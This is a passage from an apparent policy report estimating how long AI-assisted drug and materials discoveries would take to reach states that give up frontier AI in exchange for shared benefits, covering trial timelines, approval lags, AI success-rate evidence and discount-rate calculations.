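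AI cannot account for most of the difference in speed, because the disease itself made testing faster. People with mild COVID-19 usually recover or get worse within days, so researchers can see a drug's effect within a few weeks. Patients take a COVID-19 antiviral for a few days rather than years, so the animal tests can be shorter too. During a wave of infections, hospitals can quickly find hundreds of suitable patients.

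Mprosevir also had a familiar target. It blocks 3CLpro, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply, according to Life.ru's *ИИ ускорил поиск лекарства* (2026). Paxlovid, Pfizer's COVID-19 treatment, acts on the same enzyme and had been in use since the end of 2021. The Westlake team therefore did not have to find out whether blocking it would help patients, a question Insilico still has to answer about TNIK.

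Finally, conditional approval lets a company start selling a drug while it collects the remaining evidence. The three-and-a-half-year figure comes from the university. Its announcement, as Global Times reported it, included no trial results, so it doesn't show how well the drug works.

A state that signs an agreement for medicines against acute infections could therefore expect them years earlier than one that signs for drugs against chronic disease. Tuberculosis falls in between, because it is an infection but the newer treatments for drug-resistant cases take about six months, and researchers then have to watch for relapse, commonly for another year. A trial can therefore need a year and a half of follow-up, longer than rentosertib's.

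### Approval in one country and use in another

A company has to apply for approval in each country where it wants to sell a drug. Each application takes money and staff time, so companies usually start with the largest and richest markets. A small or poor country may offer too few sales to justify the effort, and its regulator may have only a few people to assess a file of many thousands of pages.

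Ahonkhai and colleagues (2016), in *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, found that products typically took four to seven years from first submission to a regulator anywhere until final approval in sub-Saharan Africa. That period includes the first regulator's review, which the registration lag leaves out. If that review took a year, the lag was three to six years, which puts the three years in the tuberculosis example at the low end.

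Much of this time was spent on reviews done one after another. A regulator in a rich country or in the country of manufacture assessed the product first. The World Health Organization (WHO) then often assessed it again for prequalification, a quality check that UN agencies and donors rely on when they buy medicines. Each African regulator began its own review only after that. The WHO now has a procedure for sharing its assessments with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days. This can avoid repeated work, but only if the company applies.

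Rich countries also wait for new medicines. The FDA approved 258 between January 2021 and February 2026. By April 2026 the British regulator had approved 145 of them, the Swiss 110 and the Canadian 98, according to EFPIA (2026), the European drug industry's federation. Europe had approved 77 per cent of the medicines that the FDA approved in 2021 but only 38 per cent of those from 2025, partly because the newest had had only months to reach Europe. Still, about a quarter of the 2021 medicines had no European approval several years later. EFPIA's members have an interest in publicising the gap because they want better terms in Europe, but their count suggests that companies enter even large markets late or not at all.

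The gap also depends on which frontier state makes the discovery. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, and 30 of them were on sale only in China. A restraining state that relied on Chinese discoveries might be the first foreign country to consider a drug, so its regulator would have no American or European review to use. An agreement could partly address this by requiring the supplier to apply for approval in the restraining state at the same time as at home.

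After a drug is approved, a health ministry still has to decide who should receive it, find the money, negotiate a price, train staff and arrange delivery. Manufacturers hesitate to expand production without firm orders, and ministries hesitate to order before they know the price and delivery date. The tuberculosis example includes one year for all this, on the assumption that the ministry prepares before approval.

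### How lenacapavir arrived within months

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months at a time, shows how short the last stage can be. The FDA approved it for prevention on 18 June 2025. South Africa's regulator approved it in October, and the first shipments reached Eswatini and Zambia in November, five months after the US approval.

Lenacapavir's maker, Gilead Sciences, and the organisations that pay for HIV programmes had done much of the work in advance. One of the two main trials took place in South Africa and Uganda, which gave African regulators evidence from their own region. None of the 2,134 women who received the drug in that trial became infected. Regulators also already knew the drug, because the European Union and the United States had approved it in 2022 for people whose HIV resists other medicines. The lag was about three years if measured from that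 first approval, and the five-month figure applies only to the drug's use for prevention.

In October 2024, eight months before the FDA's decision, Gilead gave six manufacturers royalty-free licences to make generic versions of the drug for 120 mainly low- and middle-income countries. It also applied for a European scientific opinion meant for countries outside the EU, which helped the WHO to prequalify the drug by October 2025. Regulators could use those assessments instead of starting from scratch.

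The drug also had a buyer in the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In July 2025 the Fund agreed with Gilead to buy enough for up to two million people over three years, and the US government joined the effort in September. Gilead said it would charge no more than the cost of production and delivery. Without those orders, approval in Zambia would have made little difference, because the US list price was more than $28,000 per person per year.

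The drug arrived quickly but was not widely used at first. The first shipments were small, and two million people over three years is modest when about 1.3 million people acquire HIV each year and many times more are at risk. Larger supply depends on generic makers. Two of them announced in September 2025 that they would sell the drug for about $40 per person per year from 2027. On that schedule, countries were still relying on Gilead's own production in late 2026. Likewise, a restraining state's delivery delay would not end with a shipment that covers only a few clinics.

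A benefit-sharing agreement could copy most of these arrangements, including local trials, early licences and advance orders, which would shorten the wait after a drug's first approval. But lenacapavir still had to go through its trials before any of them could take effect, and any new drug would have to do the same.

### Discoveries that need no trials in people

Many AI-enabled discoveries are not medicines. A better method for forecasting floods or scheduling a power grid can cross a border as a file, and the receiving state can begin testing it the same week. Its engineers then have to connect it to existing systems, feed it local data and check that it works under local conditions. A flood model trained on rivers with many gauges may do badly on a river with few. This can take months or years, but the state does much of the work itself and can speed it up by hiring people. (Software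 that diagnoses patients is an exception, because regulators often treat it as a medical device and may ask for clinical evidence.)

New materials can take as long as drugs to reach use. The US government's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the usual time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years. The lithium-ion battery, one of its examples, began in laboratories in the mid-1970s and reached wide use only in the late 1990s. A manufacturer has to turn a process that may make a few grams in a laboratory into one that makes tonnes of consistent quality at a price customers will pay. It may have to design new equipment or build a factory before it knows whether it can do this.

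New materials, like new drugs, need to be observed over time. A coating for solar panels should survive 25 years of weather, so manufacturers age panels artificially to avoid waiting that long for results. One standard test keeps them at 85 degrees Celsius and 85 per cent humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Such tests find many faults quickly, but a panel that passes can still fail outdoors under conditions the test does not reproduce. Buyers of aircraft parts or bridge steel ask for more evidence because a failure could kill people.

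Industrial enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions in factories, get through regulation faster unless they go into food or animal feed. The delays usually come from scaling up production and raising money. *An engineered PET depolymerase to break down and recycle plastic bottles* (Tournier et al., 2020) described an enzyme, redesigned with the help of computer models, that broke at least 90 per cent of a batch of plastic down into its building blocks within 10 hours. The French company Carbios planned a full-scale recycling plant around it. In December 2024, more than four years after the paper, the company postponed construction because it still had to secure part of the funding. The enzyme already worked, but a plant costs hundreds of millions of euros, and the recycled plastic has to compete with cheap new plastic made from oil.

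A restraining state with a licence for such an enzyme would face the same costs at home. It could spend years raising the money for a plant, or import the finished product and leave the factory jobs in the frontier state.

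## How far AI could shorten the wait

AI could bring a promised medicine forward by speeding up the steps of its development, by supplying more candidates at once, or by picking candidates that are less likely to fail. With more candidates or fewer failures, more drugs arrive and the first success comes sooner, but only faster steps shorten the time it takes to develop a particular drug.

The agreement's terms determine which of these effects help a restraining state. If the agreement covers a single named drug, only faster steps bring delivery closer. The tuberculosis agreement covers any suitable drug that companies in the frontier state find with AI, so its restraining state would benefit from all three effects.

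### Faster steps

Suppose a drug takes 4 years of work before human trials, 7 years of trials and 1 year of regulatory review, or 12 years in all. If AI makes the work before trials *a* times faster and the trials *b* times faster, the total becomes 4/*a* + 7/*b* + 1 years.

| Change | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Work before trials 30 to 40 per cent shorter | 2.4 to 2.8 | 7 | 1 | 10.4 to 10.8 |
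| Work before trials ten times faster | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Work before trials instant | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Work before trials ten times faster, trials halved | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.9 |

The second row is closest to present practice. Singh estimates that AI can shorten early discovery by 30 to 40 per cent. Applying this to all four years is generous, because about one of them is spent on animal tests. A tenfold speed-up of those four years would make the whole path only 1.4 times as fast, and instant discovery would save only another five months.

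Patients in the restraining state would wait longer than these totals. In the tuberculosis example, registration lag and preparation add four years, bringing the wait to 16 years with no help from AI and 8.9 years in the last row of the table. Applying for approval in both states at the same time could save up to three of those four years without any AI, nearly as much as a tenfold speed-up in discovery would save.

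Halving the time trials take is a demanding assumption. If AI eliminated the 17 months of gaps between trials in IQVIA's data and halved the 16 months of enrolment in each of the three phases, it would save 17 + 3 × 8 = 41 months, cutting the seven years to about three and a half. Some of that saving looks feasible, because software can already search health records for eligible patients and draft documents for regulators.

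In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital says he expects AI to help with statistics and medical writing. He does not expect it to take over the slow parts of large trials, such as negotiating with hundreds of sites around the world and enrolling patients at each. Some of the slowness is also deliberate. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes a ten-year process with bottlenecks meant to make sure that drugs are safe.

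### Fewer failures

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Multiplying BIO's success rates for each stage from 2011 to 2020 gives a drug entering Phase 1 about a 7.9 per cent chance of approval (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91). The odds have since worsened, to 6.7 per cent for 2014 to 2023, according to Citeline's sample of 10,954 development programmes.

The best-known evidence on AI is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who screened the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Reports of their work usually give success rates of 80 to 90 per cent in Phase 1 and about 40 per cent in Phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 of 24 compounds in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2.

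| Stage | All drugs, 2011 to 2020 | AI-discovered drugs, 2024 analysis | PitchBook's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 80% |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 40% |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 58% (assumed) | 60% |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 91% (assumed) | 92% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 18.5% | 17.7% |

The projection comes from Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025), in *2026 Healthcare Outlook*, a report by the investment data company PitchBook. They expect the early results to persist and the later stages to barely change, which would more than double the overall success rate. They present this as an excellent opportunity for investors in young biotech companies.

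The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck, because if the true success rate were 52 per cent, 21 or more successes in 24 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. But the compounds are not a random sample, and the analysis included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Such drugs have usually already passed safety tests, which could have raised the Phase 1 rate.

The Phase 2 result shows very little because it comes from only ten trials, four of them successful. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent. Even if the true rate were 29 per cent, the current industry average, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Whether 40 per cent is an improvement also depends on the baseline. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* finds an advantage over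 the 29 per cent average, but other accounts use a historical average of about 40 per cent, which leaves no advantage. ProMarket cites the same small sample to argue that AI has made almost no difference to the clinical trials and failures that account for most of a drug's cost.

Newer figures for Phase 2 also conflict. Roland reports that in the latest three-year window, AI-enabled programmes at small biopharma companies had a Phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent, well above that of comparable programmes without AI, but the two groups did equally well in Phase 2. His colleagues at IQVIA verified that each programme had used AI, which left a fairly small group. The news outlet PYMNTS reports that 45 per cent of AI-focused biotechs' programmes advance from Phase 2, against 29 per cent for the industry, but cautions that the clinical data are limited. Even if the 45 per cent figure came from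 20 trials, 9 of them successful, the confidence interval would run from 23 to 68 per cent, which includes the industry's rate.

The Phase 2 success rate has a large effect on how many drugs win approval. If Phase 1 success is 75 per cent and every later stage stays at the industry average, 11.5 per cent of drugs win approval. If Phase 2 success also rises to 45 per cent, 17.8 per cent do.

#### Why the later stages may differ

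All these totals are based on the assumption that drugs found with AI will do about as well in Phase 3 as other drugs. Roland could not test this because too few of the programmes he studied had reached that phase.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI could therefore be good at designing safe, drug-like molecules without being any better at choosing targets. AI programmes could also be working on easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an argument by Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

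If that explains the good Phase 1 results, a restraining state can infer little from them about drugs for neglected diseases, where researchers have fewer proven targets. Drugs aimed at familiar targets might succeed in Phase 3 more than 58 per cent of the time, and those aimed at new targets less often. AI might also be helping weak drugs pass Phase 1 only to fail later. Roland answers that this would have lowered the Phase 2 success rate, which has not fallen, although his small sample could hide a modest drop.

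Individual failures fit the view that safety is easier to achieve than efficacy. In September 2024, Recursion reported that its drug for a neurovascular condition was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but it did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico, has an incentive to claim better odds, but he told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate because too few have completed late-stage development.

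### More candidates at once

A frontier state with better tools could put many more drugs into trials each year. To see how this changes the date of the first success, suppose each drug spends eight years in trials and review, new drugs enter trials once a year, and each succeeds or fails independently.

| Drugs entering trials each year | Chance that each succeeds | Average wait for the first approval |
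|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 19.7 years |
| 1 | 17.7% | 12.6 years |
| 10 | 7.9% | 8.8 years |
| 10 | 17.7% | 8.2 years |

If one drug enters trials each year and each has a 7.9 per cent chance of success, the first success is on average the 12.7th drug, which enters trials 11.7 years after the first. With ten drugs a year, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one from the first year succeeds, so most of that wait disappears. Every row still includes the eight years of trials and review. A larger supply of candidates could therefore give a state its first good tuberculosis drug a decade sooner, even if AI did not shorten trials.

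However, real drugs don't fail independently. If ten candidates act on the same target and the target is wrong, all ten fail. Companies tend to crowd around the same targets. In 2024, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) takes these figures from Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro. Over the preceding decade, the number of drugs in development nearly doubled, while the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year fell sharply.

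Testing capacity is another limit. Testing ten times as many drugs takes roughly ten times as many patients and trial sites, and enrolment is already slowing. Without more of both, companies would have to delay testing some candidates, and AI would have shifted the wait from discovery to clinical trials. A restraining state with many tuberculosis patients could help by building its own trial sites.

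Companies can free some money and patients for testing other drugs by dropping weak ones sooner. BioSpace's *With tech backing, AI biotechs force biopharma into ‘fail-fast’ drug development* describes how technology investors are pushing drug makers to find out early where a product might fail.

### Could AI shrink the trials themselves?

The most ambitious forecasts depend on AI changing trials as well as laboratory work. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. He thought it might be possible to end all disease within a decade or so.

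Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. He is right that smaller benefits take more patients to detect. In a simple comparison of two groups, each needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² patients, where *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients and *d* is the average benefit that the trial should be able to detect. If *s* is 250 mL of lung capacity, each group needs 100 patients to detect a benefit of 100 mL, but only 25 to detect a benefit of 200 mL.

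Smaller trials enrol patients faster, but follow-up takes just as long, and smaller trials miss rare side effects. To be 95 per cent confident that a side effect affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, researchers need to observe about 3,000 patients without a single case, however well the drug works. Amodei's examples include the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised within a year. Those trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and were fast mainly because infections were common and governments paid for work to be done in parallel. Few diseases that a benefit-sharing agreement might cover would attract as much money or spread as quickly.

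#### Missing biology

Sceptics mainly object that nobody understands human biology well enough. Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that there are good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins but none of patients. Patients differ in their genes, environment and response to treatment, and two people with the same diagnosis may have different diseases.

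*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, an August 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* led by Andreas Bender, develops this objection in detail. Bender and his co-authors call the evidence of AI's clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Databases hold more than a million compounds known to act on a biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. A drug has to do more than act on a target, so getting better at finding compounds that do may add few drugs.

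Shaywitz, a co-author, says that when the group modelled equal improvements across development, better clinical success around Phase 2 made the most difference. This is probably because fewer drugs pass Phase 2 than Phase 1. Based on BIO's stage rates, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9 to about 15 per cent if every drug passed Phase 1, and to about 27 per cent if every drug passed Phase 2 instead. Much of the work on AI nevertheless goes into finding compounds, because researchers have plenty of data there and can test predictions quickly.

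Koller makes a similar point about the speed of feedback. Programmers learn within seconds whether their code runs, but drug developers may need a trial lasting several years to learn whether they were right. She compares today's AI-designed molecules to well-made keys for the wrong locks. She still expects AI to transform human health eventually, and she thinks researchers can do this with targeted models of particular diseases, without first mapping all of biology.

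Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, a biotech investment firm, partly agrees with both camps. He told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once researchers have more data on cells and populations. He also said that moving faster requires regulatory reform.

#### Earlier signs of success

An early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome could shorten a trial much more than better administration could. In tuberculosis trials, a blood test that predicted relapse could spare researchers most of the year they spend watching for it. AI might find such a predictor in data from past patients.

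Researchers would then have to prove that the early signal works. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at Merck, says that a company needed a lot of validation before it would drop a drug because of one, and that regulators require far more before they accept one as a trial's main measure. To validate an early signal, researchers usually have to record both the signal and the later outcome in many patients. The first trials to use it would therefore take as long as trials do now, and only later drugs would get shorter trials.

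Competitors can also use a validated marker, so the company that pays to validate it keeps only part of the gain. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations and public funders may have to pay. Under a benefit-sharing agreement, frontier states could pay to validate markers for diseases common in the restraining states. A validated marker for tuberculosis, for example, could shorten the trial of every later tuberculosis drug.

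Levitt is more hopeful about timing than his remark on patients suggests. "I would not be surprised if in five years, Phase III is predictable," he said. That would be 2031, when the drug in the tuberculosis example enters its first human trial, so the drug could in principle benefit. But regulators would want to see many predictions confirmed by actual trials, which take years, before they let a prediction replace one. Levitt's forecast, like those of Amodei and Hassabis, is one person's judgement, and the other two also run companies that sell or develop the technology.

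### What regulators have changed

Regulators have started to accept AI as a tool in drug development. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence for the agency's decisions. Singh explains that the guidance sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible for a particular use. It does not cover AI in early discovery. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have since introduced ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, according to PYMNTS, and the FDA has reported more than 1,500 submissions involving AI.

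These rules clarify what evidence a company must supply, but they don't remove any trials. They will probably affect the timetable through particular tools. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a system that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease. If it makes the scores more consistent, *s* in the formula above gets smaller, and future trials can enrol fewer patients.

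The FDA is also trying to speed up the process directly. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with antibodies, and to rely more on computer models and lab-grown tissue. In June of that year it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, meant to cut a review of 10 to 12 months to one or two. On the 12-year path, dropping the animal tests would save about a year at most, and a two-month review would save ten months. Together they would bring 12 years down to a little over 10, if the company has no other work to finish in the time the animal tests would have taken.

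A medicine for tuberculosis in another country might not count as an American national priority, so a benefit-sharing agreement would have to ask for priority status explicitly. A quick FDA decision also doesn't speed up the restraining state's own review. Roland mentions that Japan's regulator has published a plan for using AI in its work. A smaller agency could use similar software to review applications faster, though its staff would still have to check the results.

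### Zasocitinib and the AI label

By the end of 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. European regulators are also reviewing it. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo.

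Approval seems likely with results like these, but it would be little evidence of AI's ability to find new treatments. The biotech company Nimbus discovered the compound by using machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The target, a protein called TYK2, was already known. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for the compound, which the company identified in 2020.

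Zasocitinib is more useful as evidence of how long drug development takes. An approval decision in early 2027 would come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, which is fast by industry standards. Like mprosevir, the COVID-19 drug, it had a known target and trials that could show a result quickly. Even under these conditions, a state that had signed an agreement in 2020 would have given up frontier AI for about seven years before the first approval anywhere.

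The dispute over the label could also cause trouble in a contract. If an agreement promises "AI-discovered" medicines, the supplier could say that a valuable drug is not covered because it came from physics software or the supplier's chemists. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma given every six months, raises the same difficulty because Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise the drug. Its two Phase 3 trials, of 786 people each, should report their main results in late 2028 or early 2029. A drafter could avoid the argument by listing diseases and covering every new drug for them, whatever tools its makers used.

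### Specialised tools or frontier models

The AI-enabled drugs that have come furthest so far don't support the assumption that such medicines depend on frontier models. Nimbus had zasocitinib in 2020 and Insilico chose rentosertib in early 2021, both before ChatGPT existed, and both companies relied on software built for drug discovery. Advocates of AI made that assumption in September 2026 when, as Primack and Rychlewski report, they answered calls to slow frontier AI development by warning that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines.

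Specialised tools are still improving. Singh reports that in 2025, with only 20 candidates per target, new antibody-design models achieved success rates of 16 to 20 per cent in laboratory tests, about 100 times better than existing methods. BioSpace reports that Isomorphic Labs, which builds on DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not disclosed any drug candidates.

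A general halt would still allow many of these tools. MIRI's draft limits would let a developer train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Larger biological models could exceed the limits. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs new proteins, which is just above the threshold for the draft's ban. A successor would need the draft's exception for uses such as medical technology.

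Optimists such as Amodei have in mind a general system that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing laboratory work. Amodei says explicitly that he does not mean a tool for analysing data. Anthropic took a step towards such a system in 2026 with Claude Science, a workbench for life scientists. A general system might help researchers choose drug targets, a task for which specialised chemistry tools are of little use. The evidence so far is thin. Singh wrote in February 2026 that robotic laboratories run by AI had not yet shown that they could find validated drug candidates on their own.

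If researchers most lack patient data, as Koller and Nelsen believe, a better general model would add less than Amodei expects, and a halt would delay fewer medicines. Scientists could keep collecting that data during the halt.

In a two-tier agreement, how much the frontier state has to offer depends on whether finding the best drugs requires frontier AI. The restraining state gives up frontier AI but not specialised software, so its own laboratories could use AlphaFold and similar tools to look for a tuberculosis drug from the first day. If such tools are enough, the frontier state is promising drugs that others could also find, and it mostly adds money, trial capacity and experience with regulators. If only frontier systems can find the best drugs, its promise is worth much more, but nobody has discovered those drugs yet, so their trials have still to begin.

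## What a later benefit is worth today

A government that signs the tuberculosis agreement in 2027 has to weigh losses that begin that year against a drug that may reach its clinics in 2041. It can compare the two by converting both to present values. At a discount rate *r*, 1 unit of loss or benefit that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* today.

### The break-even benefit

Suppose restraint costs a state 1 unit every year, forever, where a unit might be $100 million. At 5 per cent interest, 20 units in the bank would pay out 1 unit a year without shrinking, so 20 units today would make up for the loss. In general, a permanent loss of 1 unit a year has a present value of 1/*r* units, where *r* is the annual interest rate.

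In return, the state may gain *b* units a year for good, starting after *T* years, with probability *p*. If the benefit arrives, it will be worth *b*/*r* in year *T*. Today it is worth less, because the state has to wait and may get nothing, so its present value is *p* × *b* / (*r* × (1 + *r*)^*T*). The state breaks even when this equals 1/*r*, and *r* then cancels from both denominators:

*b* = (1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

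With an even chance of success, the formula gives these yearly benefits for each unit of yearly loss:

| Discount rate | 12-year wait | 17-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 10.1 |

At 5 per cent, a state that loses $100 million a year would need medicines worth about $360 million a year to come out even. The 12-year wait alone multiplies the required benefit by 1.8, and the even chance of failure doubles it. The last column adds a registration lag of five years. (An even chance is roughly what eight typical drug candidates entering human trials would offer between them, if they failed independently. A government can allow for default risk by lowering *p* or by adding to *r*.)

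The results depend heavily on how long the loss and the benefit last. The agreement might bring a drug only ten years earlier than it would have come anyway. Restraint might also end after a fixed term. With a 12-year wait, an even chance and a rate of 5 per cent, these changes have large effects:

| Restraint lasts | Benefit lasts | Break-even benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| For good | For good | 3.6 |
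| For good | 10 years | 9.3 |
| 5 years | For good | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.0 |

A government that gives up frontier AI permanently to get some drugs ten years earlier therefore needs a very large yearly benefit. Giving it up for five years to get the drugs equally early is much easier to justify, provided the duty to supply them lasts beyond those five years.

### Where the rate comes from

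The usual starting point is a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* in 1928:

*r* = *δ* + *μg*

Here *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which a benefit counts for less just because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *μ* is 1.25, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. When people expect to be richer in 2041 than in 2027, an extra pound in 2041 will do less good, so it should count for less now.

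The British government worked out its rate this way. The Green Book, its Treasury's manual for judging public projects, set *δ* at 0.5 per cent, *μ* at 1 and *g* at 2 per cent, then added 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, which made 3.5 per cent. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended keeping *δ* but cutting expected growth (*g*) to 1.5 per cent and raising *μ* to 1.25, which gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 = 2.375 per cent. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of a rare economic disaster makes saving more valuable. After comparing the result with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2 per cent for risk-free benefits.

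They added 1 per cent to this for ordinary public projects, which tend to yield most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least. Pandemic preparedness and similar protection against disaster yield most when the economy is doing badly, so Freeman and Groom recommend subtracting 0.5 instead, which makes the rate 1.5 per cent. A promised antiviral for the next pandemic might qualify for the lower rate, which would reduce its break-even benefit over 12 years from 2.9 to 2.4. A tuberculosis drug probably would not, because patients need it in good years and bad.

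An older method starts from what the money could earn elsewhere. HM Treasury used it until 2003, basing its rate on the return funds would have earned if left in the private sector. For example, a state that would otherwise invest in railways could ask whether the promised medicines would be worth more than the return on railways.

Freeman and Groom warn against using any standard discount rate for the largest projects, which can change the growth of the economy. They prefer to estimate directly how each outcome would affect people's welfare. For irreversible decisions, they recommend calculating the value of keeping an option open, as in the earlier calculation for a state that might start a frontier programme in five years. Giving up frontier AI could have very large effects and be hard to reverse, so a break-even figure can only be part of a government's assessment.

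### Rates that governments use

In September 2026 the UK Treasury announced that it would cut its discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. John Healey, the Chancellor, confirmed the change in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also promised to review the rate every five years.

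The United States has moved in the opposite direction, back to higher discount rates. In 2023 the Biden administration issued a new version of Circular A-4, its instructions for assessing regulations, with a rate of 2 per cent for the next few decades. Under the previous version, from 2003, agencies were to use both 3 and 7 per cent (National Law Review). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) brought that version back in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In April the OMB's director reinstated a 1992 circular on public investment, whose standard rate is 7 per cent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

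OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, also uses a 7 per cent discount rate in its accounts. Its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives the example of an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2025, which OIRA records as $187 million in 2024 terms.

| Institution | Rate | Break-even benefit, 12-year wait, even chance |
|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury, new rate | 3% | 2.9 |
| US agencies, 2023 rules (withdrawn) | 2% | 2.5 |
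| US agencies, 2003 rules (in force) | 3% and 7% | 2.9 and 4.5 |
| NICE, standard rate | 3.5% | 3.0 |
| NICE, exceptional cases | 1.5% | 2.4 |
| Asian Development Bank, most projects | 9% | 5.6 |
| Asian Development Bank, social projects | 6% | 4.0 |

NICE decides which treatments the health service in England should offer. According to Maloney and Afentou's *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, it discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5 per cent, but allows 1.5 per cent in exceptional circumstances to reflect the long-term benefits of treatments that may cure patients. That practice predates the Treasury's cut. The Asian Development Bank's figures are the minimum returns in its 2017 guidelines.

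These rates exclude inflation. Market interest rates usually include it, so a government has to subtract expected inflation before using them in the break-even formula. A lender who earns 5 per cent while prices rise by 3 per cent gains about 2 per cent in purchasing power. Hayden Holmes's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, from the York Health Economics Consortium, puts the yield on five-year British government bonds at around 5 per cent in November 2026. In June, ten-year bonds that protect lenders from inflation yielded 1.7 per cent.

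### Why poorer states often use higher rates

Many poorer economies grow faster than Britain's. If consumption per person grows by 5 per cent a year, the Ramsey formula with Freeman and Groom's other values gives a discount rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 5 = 6.75 per cent, before any adjustment for risk. The rate is high because people who will soon be much richer have less reason to sacrifice now for their later selves. The same formula gives only 0.5 per cent for a poor country where consumption per person isn't growing.

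Such a country may still need a high discount rate because it is short of capital. It may have villages without electricity and children without routine vaccines, and spending on power or vaccines can bring large returns. If a power line would return 10 per cent a year, a government that gives up income now for medicines later also gives up the power lines it could have built with that income.

Borrowing costs support the same conclusion. In February 2024 Kenya sold $1.5 billion of dollar bonds at a yield of more than 10 per cent, while OMB (2026) forecasts that the US government will pay from 3.4 per cent on three-year debt to 4.1 per cent on 30-year debt this year. A finance ministry in Kenya's position can save about 10 per cent a year by repaying debt, or roughly 8 per cent after adjusting for US inflation. At 8 per cent, the break-even benefit after 12 years is 5.0.

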